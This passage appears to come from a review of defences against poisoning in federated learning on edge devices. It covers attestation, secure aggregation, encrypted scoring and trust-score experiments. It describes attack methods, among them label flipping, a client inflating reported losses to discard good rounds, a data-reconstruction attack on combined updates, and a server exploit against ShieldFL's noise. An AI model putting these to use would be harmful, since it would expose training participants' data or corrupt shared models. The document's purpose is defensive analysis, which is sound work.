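The system was tested with six clients that classified network traffic into ten types. When four clients flipped every label, the system's accuracy was 86.4 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent without an attack. Krum and Multi-Krum both fell below 1 per cent. With three attackers, Multi-Krum reached 89.1 per cent and the new system 89.4, so the advantage over Multi-Krum was large only when attackers were the majority.

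The trust points may not explain that advantage. The system gives clients with below-median trust a combined 20 per cent of the weight. If all six clients were in one group and the four attackers had equal scores, the median would be the attackers' score. None of them would be below it, so all six clients would have equal weight.

A check designed for attacks with synthetic data probably protected the model instead. It flags clients whose updates fail on several classes that a trusted client's model recognises, and limits their combined weight to 10 per cent. Clients that flip every label would fail on nearly all classes. The check needs correctly labelled test data, so the result is better evidence for validation than for attestation.

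The experiment ran for only three rounds, on one computer with a simulated TPM. Training took 25 to 28 per cent longer than with the other methods. A client whose program fails the check must either leave the training or upload its dataset to another machine in its organisation, which gives up some of the privacy that federated learning provides.

### Proving that the training took place

Checking a program's hash before a round doesn't prove that the device then ran that program on the right data. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) addresses this with SLAPP, a design for small devices whose processors have a protected area that ordinary software cannot alter.

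The server sends a signed request that names the training program and includes the current model and settings. The protected area verifies the request, hashes the device's program memory, switches off interrupts so that no other software can run, and then starts the program. The program must have the dataset checked against a hash that the protected area stored after the last approved change. When training ends, the protected area signs the result. The dataset starts empty and every sensor reading enters it through the same procedure, so the server can trust the whole path from sensor to update.

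This stops malware from changing stored labels or rewriting the update, however many devices it infects. It also prevents the dataset switch that would defeat a simple data check like the one in Hathout and colleagues' framework. The prototype ran on a board with a 110-megahertz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory, and trained a small model to forecast electricity use. Training took 23 seconds, and the proof added about 0.6 seconds. A desktop computer processed the results from 500 devices in less than a second. The main inconvenience is that a device can't respond to anything else while it trains, because interrupts are switched off. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe a variant that locks the relevant memory instead.

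The SLAPP paper states that SLAPP separates poisoned from authentic data without error. This holds only within its threat model, which excludes tampering with the hardware or with the surroundings that the sensor measures. For example, if the owner of an electricity meter diverts current around it, the meter produces a false reading with a valid proof.

Labels are a further problem. Nobody has to supply them in the electricity test, because each later reading serves as the correct answer for an earlier forecast, but someone has to label a roadside camera's images. If the owner labels a car "lorry", a proof of execution can establish only that the owner entered that label and that the device trained on it. Such proofs can rule out most model poisoning, but an operator still needs some way to judge the data. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest adding robust aggregation for attacks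 outside SLAPP's scope.

### Hidden updates and visible scores

Judging clients' data usually means inspecting their updates, which can reveal that data. A Russian news report, *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* (Antipov, 2026), describes an attack that recovered up to 80.2 per cent of clients' private sentences word for word. The attacker is a malicious client that analyses the combined update. It extracts the sentences it can recover completely, subtracts their contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Antipov notes that this was an experiment and that not every participant's updates would suit the attack.

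Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server by having clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients have updates of +0.10, +0.12 and −0.60, and their masks are +5, −3 and −2. The server receives 5.10, −2.88 and −2.60. These add up to −0.38, the correct total, but the server can't tell which client's update was −0.60. It also can't calculate the median update, run Krum or measure how far each client's update is from the others.

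This protection is incomplete, because the attack Antipov describes works on combined updates. But the protection still disables most scoring methods in this field. Researchers have tried to avoid the conflict between protection and scoring by scoring groups, adding noise to updates, or calculating scores on encrypted updates.

Assumpcao and Villas score each round as a whole and penalise every client that trained in a bad one. The server scores a round from the losses that clients report when they test the new model on their own data. In the experiment, nine clients reported and the server chose the six with the highest losses to train next. When one of the 12 clients was an attacker sending random noise, the method reached an accuracy of about 80 per cent. Plain averaging failed, and the trimmed mean matched the method's accuracy but can't run under secure aggregation.

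An attacker can also exploit the reported losses. The server discards a round if the average loss rises by more than 25 per cent. If eight clients report the same loss as before, a ninth can push the average over that limit by reporting more than 3.25 times the true value. The server would then discard a good model and penalise the honest clients that trained it. Using the median of the reported losses instead would prevent a single client from doing this. The false report would also make the attacker more likely to be chosen for training, because the server prioritises clients with high losses.

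A client can also add random noise to its own update before sending it. The server can still score the update, but the noise that hides the client's data also makes attackers harder to detect. In the earlier example of a slightly harmful client, honest updates had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 25 rounds were enough to distinguish the attacker. If every client added noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, the server would need about 425 rounds for the same precision, which is longer than most devices at a mobile edge would stay.

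### A flaw in encrypted scoring

Encrypted scoring is meant to let a server score clients' updates without seeing them. In ShieldFL, a 2022 design, clients send encrypted updates to one server, which adds random noise. A second server helps to decrypt the noisy values and compares each client's update with the previous round's combined update.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found that ShieldFL can reveal clients' updates to the second server. ShieldFL adds the same noise to both values in a comparison, so the second server can remove it by subtraction. Suppose a client's update is +0.10, the previous combined update is +0.04 and the noise is 3.70. The second server receives 3.80 and 3.74, and can subtract them to get +0.06. Every client downloads the combined update, so one dishonest client could pass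 it to the second server, which could then reconstruct every client's update.

Wu and colleagues argue that using different noise for the two values would make the similarity score wrong. That argument seems too strong. If the updates are $a$ and $b$ and the noise values are $r$ and $s$, then

$$(a+r)(b+s) = ab + as + br + rs.$$

The first server knows $r$ and $s$ and holds $a$ and $b$ in encrypted form. ShieldFL's encryption lets the server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, so it should be able to subtract the last three terms and keep $ab$.

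Their own solution multiplies the updates while they are still encrypted and adds noise only to the result. This needs a more powerful type of encryption, but cuts the exchanges between the servers from four to two. They also report privacy leaks in two other two-server designs, PEFL and LSFL, so an operator should be cautious about encrypted scoring that outside researchers have not examined.

All these designs assume that the two servers don't collude. In multi-access edge computing, the network operator could run one server and the company that trains the model could run the other, but the two would be business partners. Under the scheme by Wu and colleagues, a malicious server couldn't read the updates by itself, but it could falsify the result.

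Encryption also leaves any faults in the score uncorrected. ShieldFL takes the update least similar to the previous combined update as its example of a poisoned one, and gives each client a confidence of 1 minus its update's similarity to that example. The client that sent the example gets a confidence of 0, because its update has a similarity of 1 with itself. Even in a round with no attackers, ShieldFL would therefore discard one honest client's update, probably one trained on unusual data.

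### A test on five Raspberry Pis

Most of the experiments so far simulated the clients. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, Alhelou, Singh and Wang trained an intrusion detector on five Raspberry Pi 3B computers, each with 906 megabytes of memory. The devices communicated over Wi-Fi with a laptop acting as the server. The detector was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags anything it reproduces badly as a possible attack.

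The defence treats each round separately and keeps no trust scores. The server measures the size of each client's parameters and flags any client whose size is more than one standard deviation above the mean. If it flags any client, it aggregates with Krum, and otherwise with FedAvg. The first round always uses FedAvg without a check.

Two of the five devices were malicious. One multiplied its contribution by ten, and the other reversed the signs of its contribution. Two devices, including the second attacker, had data that changed over time. The table shows the F1 score for each round and the server's processing time, calculated from the paper's figures. The check took 2 to 3 seconds, compared with 1 second for FedAvg and 8 seconds for Krum.

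| Round | Clients flagged | Rule used | F1 score | Time | Time if Krum ran every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no attack | no check | FedAvg | 0.836 | 1 s | 8 s |
| 2 | 2 | Krum | 0.831 | 10–11 s | 8 s |
| 3 | 1 | Krum | 0.824 | 10–11 s | 8 s |
| 4 | 1 | Krum | 0.820 | 10–11 s | 8 s |
| Average or total | | | 0.828 | 31–34 s | 32 s |

Under attack, the model's F1 score stayed close to the 0.837 it reached without attackers. The reported average of 0.828 includes the round without an attack, and the three attacked rounds average 0.825. The score fell in every round, but four rounds are too few to tell whether it would have kept falling.

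Alhelou and colleagues claim that switching between rules takes 44 to 56 per cent less time than running Krum in every round. Their calculation assumes that FedAvg ran in 60 per cent of rounds, but it ran in only one of the four rounds. By their own timings, the adaptive method took between 3 per cent less time and 6 per cent more than Krum alone.

The method saves time only if Krum runs in fewer than about 57 to 71 per cent of rounds, depending on how long the check takes. That is unlikely with a threshold of one standard deviation. If the sizes of five honest clients' parameters were random draws from a normal distribution, at least one client would exceed the threshold and trigger Krum in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of rounds, even without attackers. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more attacks.

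The saving would not help the small devices, because the laptop does the averaging. Krum's 8 seconds is also surprisingly long, since the model has only about 4,000 parameters and a laptop can compare five lists of that length almost instantly. Most of that time probably went on reading files or other overheads, which better software could reduce. For a group this small, running a robust rule in every round seems simpler and safer.

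The test's outcome also depended heavily on the attackers being different. The second attacker reversed the signs of its updates, which leaves their size unchanged, so a size check is poorly suited to detecting it. The first attacker's enlarged updates may have triggered the use of Krum against both.

With five clients, Krum's usual guarantee covers only one attacker. Two attackers who sent the same update could have made Krum select it, as in the earlier five-client example. Attackers who inserted the same false data on both devices would come closer to sending identical updates than the pair in the experiment did.

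In separate simulations, the F1 score fell from 0.821 when 40 per cent of clients were malicious to 0.434 when 50 per cent were, which amounts to complete failure. Under another attack, plain averaging gave a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 27 per cent and an F1 score of 0.428, the same as a detector would get by raising an alarm for all traffic. In a group of five devices with two attackers, compromising one more device would give the attackers a majority.

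### How many devices can an attacker control?

The requirements depend on the kind of network. In a 2022 conference paper on production systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguished between apps with thousands to billions of phones and groups of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals. For phones, they put the practical share of malicious clients at 0.1 per cent or less. Even at 1 per cent, existing robust aggregation rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most of their tests. They also reported that real applications at the time used only plain averaging.

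They found data poisoning completely ineffective when organisations trained a model together, even if the server simply averaged their updates. They considered model poisoning unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

An industrial edge network has features of both categories. One company may own all the devices and know each by its serial number, which makes Sybil attacks difficult. But the devices may be cheap, unattended and rarely updated. In a group of five, one compromised device is 20 per cent of the clients.

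Later studies of such networks have continued to test large shares of malicious devices. Singh and colleagues used 10 to 30 per cent of 100 devices, Alhelou and colleagues two of five, and Ariffin and colleagues up to four of six. These are test settings rather than estimates of what real attackers can achieve, but such shares are easier to imagine in a small group of devices than among phones.

Attackers are even more likely to control a large share of a group if its devices are identical. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes note that service providers often install many devices of the same type, so one software flaw can expose all of them. If ten devices each have an independent 5 per cent chance of compromise, the probability that attackers control at least half of them is about 0.006 per cent. If all ten share one flaw that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of exploiting, the probability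 is 5 per cent, almost 800 times as high.

The choice of defence depends on how the attacker compromises devices. Trust scores based on comparisons between clients fail when one software flaw lets an attacker control most of the clients. In that case, attestation can detect the altered software, and a score based on the server's own labelled data can still identify harmful updates. A physical attack, such as diverting the current around a meter, usually has to target one device at a time, so an honest majority is more plausible and comparisons between clients are more useful.

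### Evidence from systems in use

None of the deployment studies discussed here documents an attacker poisoning a federated system in real use. Singh and colleagues cite two real incidents, a 2021 breach of a water treatment plant in Oldsmar and attacks on Danish energy companies in 2023, but as breaches of infrastructure rather than poisoned training. Alhelou and colleagues programmed their malicious Raspberry Pis themselves, and the other attacks were simulations or laboratory tests.

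The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen, because operators can easily miss a targeted attack. Secure aggregation also makes attacks harder to investigate, because the operator sees only the combined updates. If a model began to mistake cars for lorries, the operator might be unable to tell whether a client had poisoned it or the traffic had changed.

An operator could prepare for trust scoring by recording which devices took part in each round, their attestation results and the model's recall for every class on a fixed test set. If recall for one class fell whenever a particular device took part, the operator would have reason to inspect that device and its labels. These records contain no individual updates, so the operator could keep them even when using secure aggregation.
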